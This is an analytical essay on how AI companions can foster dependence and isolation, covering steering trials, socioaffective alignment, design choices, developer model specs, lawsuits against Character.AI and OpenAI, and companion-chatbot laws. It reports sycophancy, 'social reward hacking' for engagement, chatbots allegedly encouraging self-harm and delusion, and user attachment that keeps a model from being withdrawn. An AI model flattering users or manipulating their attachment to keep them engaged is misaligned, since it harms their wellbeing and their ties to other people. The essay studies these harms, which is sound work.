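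The estimate assumes that nothing else important differs between the models. In the trial, warmer models were also more sycophantic, so a new model that is warm but candid might not fit the curve. The trial used a single model much smaller than the leading ones, and later products may remember more, speak aloud or start conversations themselves. Developers would therefore need to repeat the trial from time to time, especially after adding a feature that changes how people relate to the product. This is difficult for companion apps because, as *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) observes, new ones frequently appear and popular ones frequently shut down.

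Researchers in other fields have found ways to speed up trials. For *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), teachers ran 39 small trials of an AI science tutor in their own classes over four weeks. The paper recommends repeating such trials as the product changes. A weakness of the study was that 30.7% of the pupils who started did not complete the final test. In medicine, *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes running a new model on the records of patients from an earlier model's trial. If both models give a patient the same result, the patient would have had similar care under either, so researchers can reuse that patient's outcome.

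Small repeated trials could work for AI companions, at least for effects that appear within weeks. Reusing old data probably would not work, because a lonely man's next message depends on the reply he gets, and two models will rarely write him the same reply. Data is easier to reuse when two models can give the same answer, such as that a scan shows a tumour.

The speed objection is therefore strong against any claim that a particular model is safe, but much weaker against findings about warmth, flattery or reminders, which developers can apply, with some care, to later models.

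### The risk to participants

A trial that looks for harm may cause some. The steering trial had ethics board approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring of participants' welfare. Yet if its five groups were equal in size, about 811 people used a warm model. Kirk and colleagues found one extra person with signs of dependency for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, which implies roughly 35 extra cases in the trial.

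The signs were mild. If a company moved a million users from a cold model to a warm one, the same rate would mean about 43,000 extra cases, and nobody would know without a study. This is a good argument for trials on consenting adults. It is less persuasive for children or people in crisis, who face the greatest risk and may be less able to give meaningful consent. Excluding them protects them from the trial, but then nobody learns how the product affects them.

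Ibrahim and colleagues suggest simulated users for such groups, though a simulated teenager has no real friendships that a model could damage. Researchers could also test reduced exposure by offering a less clingy version to a random selection of people who already use a companion heavily, so that no one gets more exposure than before. A colder model can upset people too, so even this design would need monitoring and a rule for stopping early.

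Companies often face less scrutiny than universities do. Weidinger and colleagues point out that user tests often don't get the ethics review that psychology experiments do, and that some have harmed people's wellbeing. Interviewees told Bo and colleagues that the lack of formal review in companies and non-profits holds back research with people there. Without ethics approval, a company can usually test a more affectionate character on a million users to see whether they come back, but a university needs approval to ask 500 of them whether the character made them lonelier.

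### What institutes and developers do now

Public institutes have begun to do this kind of work. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute helped run the steering trial. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST's ARIA evaluation in the United States combined model testing, attempts to provoke failures and field testing.

Choong and colleagues at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University have also developed a way to write realistic test scenarios. Experts fill in a worksheet on how people in their field use AI, who else it affects and what could go well or badly. A language model expands their answers into scenarios, and people review the results at each stage. The first 107 scenarios all concern financial services, such as support for call-centre staff. The method could extend to AI companions, with counsellors, teachers and users as the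 experts. The worksheet's entry for indirect users could then include the friends of a man who stays in.

OpenAI ran its trial of ChatGPT with MIT. Ibrahim and colleagues describe related work that paired millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the users. Researchers outside AI companies rarely have such data. *How AI Companionship Develops* names limited access to commercial companion apps as a major obstacle, and the study used its own chatbot instead.

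It is less clear whether these studies influence releases. The checks OpenAI described after the GPT-4o update included short A/B tests but no trial lasting weeks. Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation matters only if it has consequences, which requires results that arrive before the release decision and evaluators independent of the developers. Ibrahim and colleagues report that too little is known about how AI companies and governments use evaluation results.

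## Designing the relationship a system offers

Suppose a company runs a flawless trial and learns that a warmer version of its AI companion makes users feel better understood but also leads them to spend an hour less a week with friends. The choice of which version to release still depends on how much an hour with friends is worth compared with feeling understood, and on who should make that judgment. Some researchers therefore argue that testing can't settle what kind of relationship a system should offer, so developers have to decide.

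This goes further than the in-principle version of the claim, which concerns tests of a model by itself, because even a perfect study of people would leave a question open. Such a study could still settle many practical disputes by showing that one design is worse in every way that anyone cares about. The steering trial found no such design, since people felt better understood by warm models but also relied on them more.

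### When a relationship changes what people want

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. Kirk also led the steering trial. The paper starts from the usual way of fitting an AI system to human goals, in which developers specify what people want and then use their feedback to correct the system. This assumes that people's wants are stable and form outside their conversations with the system. But in a long relationship, the conversations can change both what users want and how they judge the replies.

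Socioaffective alignment means fitting a system to people's goals while accounting for how the person and the system influence each other. It complements socio-technical analysis, which usually looks at institutions and markets, by looking closely at one user and one system.

The man who stops seeing his friends shows why satisfying a user's present wishes can't be the only aim. Suppose that in January he rates an evening with friends 7 out of 10 and an evening with the chatbot 5. By July, after months of easy conversation with the chatbot, he rates friends 4 and the chatbot 6. Staying in is then two points worse than seeing friends by his January ratings, but two points better by his July ratings. A company that measured only his satisfaction with the chatbot would record an improvement. Both sets of ratings are sincere, so further measurement won't settle which one the company should serve.

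Kirk and colleagues call the worst version of this "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its makers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to clean up more mess. In the social version, a system uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing, and this can happen without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues also quote the chief executive of Replika, who asked "how can you not fall in love with" a companion that is always there and never criticises.

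Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas. One is between the interests of a person's present and future selves. If a man asks a chatbot to agree that he should skip a party, agreement comforts him tonight, but a challenge might serve him better over the year. They suggest that a system could add deliberate friction, or offer evidence and argument, if the user wants that kind of help.

Closeness also conflicts with autonomy. People take advice more readily from someone they feel close to, so a companion that knows the man well is as well placed to keep him at home as to get him out of the house. Nobody would object to a friend changing what he wants by talking him into joining a choir, but Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell a legitimate change in someone's preferences from undue influence.

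The last dilemma is that an AI companion may relieve loneliness while also making it easier to retreat from other people.

The steering trial partly supports this theory. A month with a warm model raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future, so at least one preference changed. The trial did not show that people came to value their friends less, which would be the most important change.

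### What would make a relationship appropriate

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) approach the question through the ethics of relationships between people. Most of them work at Google DeepMind or Google Research. They look for minimum requirements that any relationship with an AI assistant should meet, and leave people free to decide what they want beyond that. The table applies their four values to the invented man.

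| Value | What an appropriate relationship needs | Where the man's evenings could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Its burdens do not consistently outweigh its benefits | Possibly nowhere at first, since he enjoys them |
| Flourishing | It leaves people room to become who they want to be | The chatbot accepts every excuse, so he never has to ask himself why he stays in |
| Autonomy | People make informed choices, free of coercion and manipulation | Nobody told him that the habit might change what he wants |
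| Care | Whoever takes on a person's needs attends to them | The company closes the service and he loses his only regular conversation |

Benefit and flourishing differ mostly in timescale. Developers tend to optimise for choices people make in the moment, such as a click or a thumbs-up, because these are easy to record. Manzini and colleagues contrast these choices with the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and had time to think.

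Manzini and colleagues assume that an assistant feels nothing and can only imitate care, so they place the responsibility for care on the developer. They treat every relationship between a user and an assistant as having three parties (user, assistant and developer). The developer has by far the most power, because it can change or close the product at any time and the user can do nothing comparable. Doctors and therapists have professional duties because people depend on them, and Manzini and colleagues think this reasoning extends to developers, though the exact duties may not.

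They acknowledge that their account relies on Western ethics and mostly leaves out effects on other people. It gives a company good questions to ask but doesn't rank the values, so the company still has to weigh the answers. For example, if the man has thought about his evenings and likes them, autonomy is a reason to leave him alone, while flourishing may be a reason to give him a chatbot that argues with him.

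### Memory and persona

Memory ought to be one of the most important design choices. It gives a series of chats continuity and makes a companion hard to replace, two features that Kirk and colleagues take from research on human relationships. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) lists persistent memory among the features that make companions feel supportive but may take the place of practice with real people. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warns that tailoring memory and tone to a person can create false intimacy.

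Memory made little difference in the steering trial, but participants had only about 20 short conversations, many of them about politics, so the model had little to remember. Memory might have a stronger effect after someone has confided in a model for two years.

Memory can also protect people, since a model needs it to detect that someone keeps turning down invitations. A developer could allow that use but not let the model bring up things the user once confided just to keep them talking.

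A persona (a name and a stable personality) encourages people to treat software as a social being. *Tool or Companion?* (Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) calls this misleading and risky, and argues that conversational AI should be mainly a tool that supports human systems. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues) is less critical, noting that the effects of human-like AI are often benign.

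Removing the persona would not remove attachment. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, used simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. None of the trials described so far compared a named character with a plain assistant, so the size of the persona's own effect is unknown.

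### Expressions of feeling

Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers not design assistants to create emotional dependence, for example by having an assistant suggest that it missed the user. This is probably the best supported of the proposed restrictions. In the steering trial, turning the vector down from its moderately warm setting reduced attachment. But the vector also changed humour and self-disclosure, so the trial can't show how much of the reduction came from changing simulated emotion.

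Some of the other ideas have not yet been tested in experiments. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) discusses many traits, including a companion's tendency to make users feel protective of it, and presents the links from each trait to harm as hypotheses to test.

Another design question is whether a developer can make a model warm without making it sycophantic. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours in the model that the company can train and test independently. The two rose together in the steering trial, but this doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because a single vector can move two traits that other training methods could separate. Therapists already combine friendliness with emotional distance, and Manzini and colleagues suggest their professional norms as a template. A trial of a model that is warm but candid would show whether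 those norms work for software.

### Time limits and prompts towards other people

Time limits are easy to build, but the evidence for them is poor. Manzini and colleagues raise the possibility of pop-up notices for adults after long use and firmer limits that parents can set for children. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* lists usage limits among the safeguards still under consideration. No trial described so far tested a time limit, and hours of use are a weak sign of harm. A fixed limit could also cut someone off during a bad night.

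A limit that users set for themselves avoids some of these problems. In January, the man could ask the chatbot to speak up if he turns down three invitations in a row. If it speaks up in April, it is acting on his own earlier judgment rather than the company's view of how he should live.

A developer can also make conversations easier to leave. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, has advised companies to make their chatbots slower to ask follow-up questions, according to *AI craziness mitigation efforts*. A reply that ends in a question invites another message, so this change might shorten conversations without forbidding anything.

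Encouraging users to contact other people has somewhat better support, because texting a stranger every day reduced loneliness in a trial where talking to a supportive chatbot did not. But the researchers supplied the stranger, whereas a chatbot can only suggest calling a friend. A developer could test whether users follow such suggestions by randomly varying the encouragement and asking consenting users a month later how often they had seen other people.

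### Withdrawing a model people are attached to

In early 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed some of its companions' features. Manzini and colleagues describe users who felt that they had lost their best friend, or that their partner had "got a lobotomy and will never be the same". Most such accounts come from people upset enough to post about it, so they show that removing features can cause grief, but not how often. Few people in the steering trial felt worse after saying goodbye to the model, but they had used it for a month at most.

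Attachment can also stop a company from withdrawing a model when it should. Safety researchers want people to be able to correct or shut down an AI system without it resisting. Kirk and colleagues point out that strong emotions in users can have the same effect as resistance. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* recounts how OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, then reversed course when users protested. GPT-4o, which was sycophantic, therefore stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

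Manzini and colleagues argue that developers should not build products for needs they lack the competence to meet, and that a developer whose users depend on a product should take steps to reduce the harm of ending it. They don't specify the steps, but obvious candidates are long notice, a period when the old and new models are both available, and a way for people to keep their conversations. A company could compare these with little added harm by withdrawing a model from randomly chosen groups in different ways, since everyone will lose it anyway.

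### Companions as practice for human connection

In their report on the Stanford workshop, Linthicum and colleagues favour a single design principle, that companions should help people practise human connection and not replace it. They apply this to general-purpose chatbots too, because they regard companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category".

An advantage of this principle is that it defines success by what happens outside the chat. When a shy man rehearses asking a colleague to lunch, the rehearsal worked if he later asks her. The principle also implies that a good companion should sometimes be difficult. Robert Mahari of Stanford, quoted in Mashable's *Everything you need to know about AI companions* (2025), says people can now have "a relationship that consists only of receiving". Such a relationship offers no practice in giving. A companion built for practice might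 play a colleague who says no, or who wants to talk about her own day.

The principle fits some users badly. A housebound widow, for example, may have nobody to practise for, and a companion that keeps sending her towards other people would remind her of that every day.

The report recommends that companies build safeguards and resist the incentive to maximise engagement, and that academics produce long-term studies and shared benchmarks. It also recommends closer partnerships between them, because companies hold the data and outside researchers are independent. It favours checking age on the device rather than separately in every app, but no trusted third-party system yet exists to do this at scale.

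Participants came from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI, universities and campaign groups. They disagreed about how far companies should restrict erotic role-play by adults, how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster, and when protecting adults becomes paternalism. More data would help with these disputes but wouldn't end them, because people who agree on how much attachment a design produces can still disagree about whether it is too much.

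### What developers have written down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, included a rule in its October version headed "Respect real-world ties". The rule prohibits the model from taking part in any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for meaningful relationships with people. OpenAI gave the rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build apps on the model could override it.

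The examples allow a good deal of closeness. If a user confesses romantic feelings, the model may answer warmly and say the feelings are fine as long as they don't lead the user to withdraw from life, but it must not return the feelings or claim to understand the user better than others do. If a user wants to drop all their friends, the model should acknowledge the frustration and suggest talking to the friends. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* also commits the company to encouraging offline relationships for users under 18.

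The rule describes an effect on a person, so OpenAI can't check compliance by grading replies alone. It would have to follow users over time.

OpenAI has reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes facilitating agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. New guidance covers how models should use memories to understand what people want. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the spec.

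The new text also takes a position on the conflict between what a user wants now and what they will want later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model optimised for immediate approval fails its users, but that one which privately decides what they "really" want is "risking paternalism or worse". The model should consider what a user might think on reflection, for example that they regret sending an angry email, and may raise the point. It should not substitute its forecast for the user's own decision. So the chatbot could ask the man whether he might regret missing the party, but would then have to accept his answer.

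Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and help little with hard cases. An angry email is an easy case because the sender regrets it the next morning, while the man may take a year to feel regret, if he ever does.

Anthropic has said less directly about companionship. In June 2025 it published a study of people who turn to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) described the study as Anthropic's first formal acknowledgment of such use. Tom's Guide's *New study reveals how many people are using AI for companionship* reported that Anthropic named unhealthy attachment as a risk of AI systems but stressed that Claude is not designed for emotional support and connection. If companionship is a mode of use, though, the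 company still has to decide how Claude should treat people who use it that way, whatever it was designed for.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Testers can fairly easily check whether a system follows a rule against exclusive language. A general disposition to care about someone's life is harder to test for, but it might work better in situations the rules don't cover.

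### The objection from paternalism

Adults choose many things that take them away from their friends, such as training for marathons, writing novels or joining silent religious orders. Companies that sell to them don't check whether they are lonely. A developer that discourages closeness with a chatbot treats this one choice as suspect, while knowing very little about the lives of the people it is deciding for. The evidence of harm is also modest, as warm models had no detectable effect on average emotional health over a month. People with the fewest alternatives may lose the most from a colder product. It is also worrying that a handful of companies can decide how close a billion people get to a chatbot, even if those companies mean well.

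Some users defend these relationships. One Replika user, whom Manzini and colleagues quote, insisted that the companions are not trivial or interchangeable goods, because they meet specific emotional needs. Another liked having a partner with no family or friends to deal with, saying "I'm in control, and I can do what I want". In *Relationships with AI systems*, a blogger worries about a friend who can't really refuse or walk away, but values the warmth, the trust and a nearly inexhaustible partner for work. Manzini and colleagues concede that people may want such a relationship precisely because the other party is not human.

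Every model has some degree of warmth, so developers can't simply leave users alone. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, attributes a model's behaviour to deliberate design decisions and to how those decisions generalise, sometimes in unintended ways. A user who is happy with a companion tuned to increase subscription renewals still did not choose that tuning. This justifies scrutinising the default setting, but not banning users from changing it.

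Taken too far, the argument that relationships change people's preferences would let a company dismiss anything a user says as a product of the relationship. Kirk and colleagues suggest a more modest standard, based on whether users would endorse the influence if they were aware of it. A developer can apply that standard without overruling users, for example by showing the man how his evenings have changed since January and asking whether he is happy about it.

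The objection is also weaker when a rule limits what a company initiates rather than what a user requests. A woman who asks her companion to say that it missed her knows where the words came from, but if the app sends her the same words after three days away, the company is using her attachment to bring her back. Forbidding that message restricts her freedom very little. OpenAI's 2025 rule went further because no user could switch it off, and a contented adult might reasonably resent it.

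Other people's interests can justify stricter limits on a relationship than the user's interests alone. Manzini and colleagues note that a relationship that is good for the user may still be inappropriate if the user neglects loved ones who depend on them. Stricter limits can also be justified for children, because adults already make many choices for them.

That leaves the adult who neglects nobody, has seen the evidence and still prefers the chatbot. If the man looks at how his life has changed since January and says he is content, none of these arguments justifies moving him to a colder model against his will. The developer could reasonably ask him again in a few months.

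## Legal duties and accountability for relational harm

OpenAI can change its rule about respecting real-world ties at any time, and a user who thinks ChatGPT has broken the rule can complain but cannot enforce it. If a company breaches a legal duty, a user, a bereaved parent or a state can take it to court. Supporters of the structural version of the claim think legal duties matter more than better testing, because they blame relational harm on business decisions that companies have reasons to keep making.

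### Safety and accountability narratives

*Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* (Maeda and Buening, 2026) presents a structural view of relational harm by contrasting two narratives. In the safety narrative, the harm is a malfunction or a user's mistake, and the company responds by adjusting the model or adding a disclosure. In the accountability narrative, the harm results from how companies design these products and profit from them, and the remedy is outside oversight.

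The two narratives give very different accounts of the man who stopped seeing his friends. A safety team might say that the chatbot accepted too many of his excuses, or that he used it too much. Maeda and Buening would say that the company designed the chatbot to be a good companion every evening and benefited when he came back. They argue that human-like features both encourage attachment and keep people engaged, so the harm can occur without a malfunction. It results from the use the company wanted and gets worse as attachment deepens, a process they call "harm creep".

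They also argue that safety work can backfire, which they call "safety theater". Training a model to be considerate makes it more likeable, which may deepen attachment, and warnings shift responsibility to the user.

The steering trial gives some reason to take the backfire argument seriously, because attachment peaked at moderate warmth rather than at the most effusive setting. But safety training can also target attachment directly, as OpenAI's October 2025 update did. Comparing how attached people become to the same model before and after such training would test the argument. Harm creep does not rule out a technical remedy either. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* discusses the same idea and treats the build-up of harm as something engineers can limit.

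### Do companies treat these harms as faults?

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety-related documents from three major AI companies. They found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments but left it unclear who was accountable. The documents presented governance mainly as a matter for internal committees and called selectively for regulation. The study interpreted public texts, so it can't show how the companies make decisions.

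In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit over the 16-year-old's death, OpenAI argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT. This argument reflects the "user error" half of the safety narrative, although defendants routinely plead every defence available to them.

Other conduct fits less well. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback before the GPT-4o update, a criticism of its own objectives. In 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company calling its steps "more conservative than our peers". Removing a product's main use for an age group goes well beyond fixing a fault, even if the company did it under pressure.

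Some relational harms are also faults in the ordinary sense. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), the most common harm that users of AI companions reported was sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content that they had neither started nor wanted. Better filters would help. Maeda and Buening are right that the safety narrative is incomplete, but replacing it entirely would neglect faults like this one.

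### How a lawsuit reaches a design decision

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. Under this test, a defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. The right-hand side is the familiar likelihood × severity of risk management. In a lawsuit, though, a judge or jury does the weighing, and can disagree with the company about how much a friendship is worth.

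Product liability focuses on the product more than on the company's conduct. In many American states, a plaintiff who claims a design was defective has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. The steering trial comes close to supplying one, since Kirk and colleagues reduced a model's relationship-seeking without making the model less helpful. A company could reply that people use companions for the warmth itself, so reducing it would make the product worse.

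Causation is the harder problem. In the steering trial, one extra person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one. Suppose the rates were 21% with cold models and 25.3% with warm ones. Then, among warm-model users who showed the pattern,

share of cases due to warmth = (25.3 − 21) ÷ 25.3 ≈ 17%

About five in six of these users would have shown the outcome anyway, assuming the warm model didn't prevent it in anyone. A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so none of these users could win on the statistics alone. Yet a company that moved a million people to the warm model would have caused tens of thousands of extra cases.

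A person who sues over harm from a chatbot may be more likely to win if the transcript contains plainly harmful replies. Individual lawsuits therefore work best for harms that are visible in the transcript, which tests and classifiers are also best at finding. Someone harmed by a chatbot that never said anything wrong would have a weak case, so lawsuits may not reach the harms that testing misses.

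Liability can also discourage research. If a company runs a trial and finds harm, plaintiffs can use the results against it, so a company may be better off not running the trial and saying it did not know. A legal duty to carry out such studies and publish them would reduce that advantage.

### Character.AI in court and in bankruptcy

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product, but only for claims about its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. This early ruling was important because product liability does not normally apply to ideas and words.

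The case never reached a jury. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the two companies also agreed in principle to settle other families' claims. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial would, but it does not decide whether the design was defective.

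Kentucky's suit makes some of the same allegations. In October 2026, a newly unredacted version of the complaint alleged that characters had encouraged users, some of them children, to harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour and noted that the company had since added safeguards. This is mildly encouraging about the current product, but a reporter's short test would miss anything that takes weeks to develop.

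Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, a Reuters story, reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

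On 2 December Character.AI announced the auction's results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a new company, won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. As of 5 December neither sale was final. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete both sales around the end of the month.

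Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company is seeking to sell its assets free and clear of claims, to the fullest extent the law allows. In general, after such a sale, people with past injuries can claim only against the old company and the money from the sale, alongside its other creditors, while the new owner gets the product and its future revenue. However, the buyer's initial offer included taking on some liabilities, and the company's large losses gave it reasons to sell that were unrelated to lawsuits.

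Still, the case shows that liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $50 million has little financial reason to care whether it causes $100 million or $1 billion of harm. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to know about the larger potential harm before setting a premium. A richer co-defendant can also help, as Google presumably did in the settlements.

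Closing the company would also have been an imperfect remedy. If no buyer had wanted to keep the platform running, Character.AI would have wound it down, and its users would have lost their companions, as Soulmate's users did.

### The fight over users' conversations

Character.AI holds the conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The assets for sale also included location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. Monitoring had therefore produced a record of which users seemed vulnerable, and bankruptcy put that record up for sale.

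In October, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). By late November the coalition had 42 members, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. They objected that the initial agreement did not limit what the buyer could do with the data. Hong reports that the buyer was formed one day before Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder, and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer confidential.

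The coalition wanted the court to exclude children's conversations at the very least. Eight days after California's attorney general announced this, Character.AI said the buyer would not receive any accounts belonging to users under 18 or any data associated with those accounts. It also denied that the deal was a sale of data, since the buyer plans to keep the platform running and adult users will keep their chat histories.

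The timing suggests that the objection worked, although the company may have planned the exclusion anyway. If the objection did work, outside oversight achieved something within weeks that no test of a model could have. But the exclusion protects only users the company can identify as under 18, so a 14-year-old who signed up with a false date of birth would presumably be transferred along with the adults.

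### The cases against OpenAI

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was in place, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) order lists the cases, including one by Allan Brooks, whose delusion ChatGPT encouraged for three weeks. The Tech Justice Law Project, which is on the plaintiffs' side, says in its *Case Update* that the suits arise from GPT-4o.

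Plaintiffs suing OpenAI in California claim that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and caused psychological harm by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concedes that no test in the release process measured sycophancy, which could matter in these cases. The plaintiffs still have to connect the missing test to each person's harm.

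*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints filed over two days in October, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Florida had sued in June. Four of the private suits were likely to join the coordinated California proceeding, so it was still growing two years after the first Character.AI suit.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. This claim is about what the company said, so it avoids much of the difficulty of showing that a design harmed a particular person. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependence. These are only allegations so far, but the suits could force OpenAI to hand over internal records, including its A/B tests.

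A company could respond to lawsuits over false reassurance by saying less about safety. Its claims would be more accurate, but users would be no better protected, so these lawsuits need to be combined with legal duties that cover the product itself.

Harm to non-users is harder to bring to court. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A neglected friend's case would be very different, but it would raise the same question of whether the company owed a duty to someone who never used its product. The company almost certainly has no legal duty to protect friendships, since friends themselves have no legal duty to stay friends.

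### Proposals for a wider duty of care

A statutory duty of care would require companies to prevent foreseeable harm and could let a regulator step in before anyone sues. It suits relational harm because it does not depend on a list of forbidden replies. If a company's own trial showed that a character was isolating teenagers, the company could breach the duty by leaving the character unchanged, even if every reply passed the company's tests.

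The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care in designing them. The Kids Online Safety Act, another Senate bill, would require online platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not cause certain harms to minors, including compulsive use, though it was written with social media in mind.

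California came closer to regulating the incentive itself when its legislature passed AB 1064. The bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, and optimising engagement at the expense of safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors.

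The objection has some force because almost any capable model could foreseeably flatter a child at some point, so a strict reading would leave few capable models on the market. A duty to take reasonable care is more workable than a duty to make harm impossible, but it leaves companies unsure what they must do until courts or regulators tell them, so they tend to ask for a list of specific requirements.

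### What the companion chatbot laws require

Newsom did sign a narrower law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. New York's law had taken effect two months earlier. The table gives their main requirements as enacted.

| | California (SB 243) | New York (General Business Law, article 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated use, with exceptions such as customer service bots | Those designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue |
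| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For anyone, if a reasonable person could be misled; always for users the company knows are minors | For everyone, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours |
| Break reminders | Every three hours for known minors | None |
| Self-harm | A public protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol for detecting and responding to it, including referral to crisis services |
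| Enforcement | People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California also requires companies to take reasonable measures against sexual content for users they know are minors. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

Neither law sets a duty about dependence or lost friendships. If the man in the example lived in New York and talked to a covered companion for two hours every evening, the law would require about 210 notices over seven months that he was not talking to a human, although he already knew this. In California, the law might require none, because he is an adult and was not misled.

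The three-hour reminder would also miss most teenagers. OpenAI reported that fewer than 2% of teenage users spent more than three hours at a stretch on ChatGPT. A teenager who talks to a companion for an hour every night could become dependent without ever seeing the reminder.

The definitions are also a problem because people who use chatbots for companionship often use general ones. California's wording could cover an assistant that remembers its users and talks warmly with them. New York's wording depends more on what the company designed the system to do, which gives a company a reason to describe its chatbot as a tool.

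Earlier drafts of SB 243 would also have required outside audits and restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can encourage compulsive use. The legislature removed both provisions before passing the bill. A safety team could add most of what remained to a finished product without changing how the product earns money, which supports Maeda and Buening's complaint about where the safety narrative leads.

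### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act fits relational harm better than either state law. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only when the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

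The ban covers systems that have this effect, even if distorting behaviour was not the objective. It also covers significant harm to other people. The Act's introductory text mentions harms that build up over time, which are the hardest kind to detect by testing single replies.

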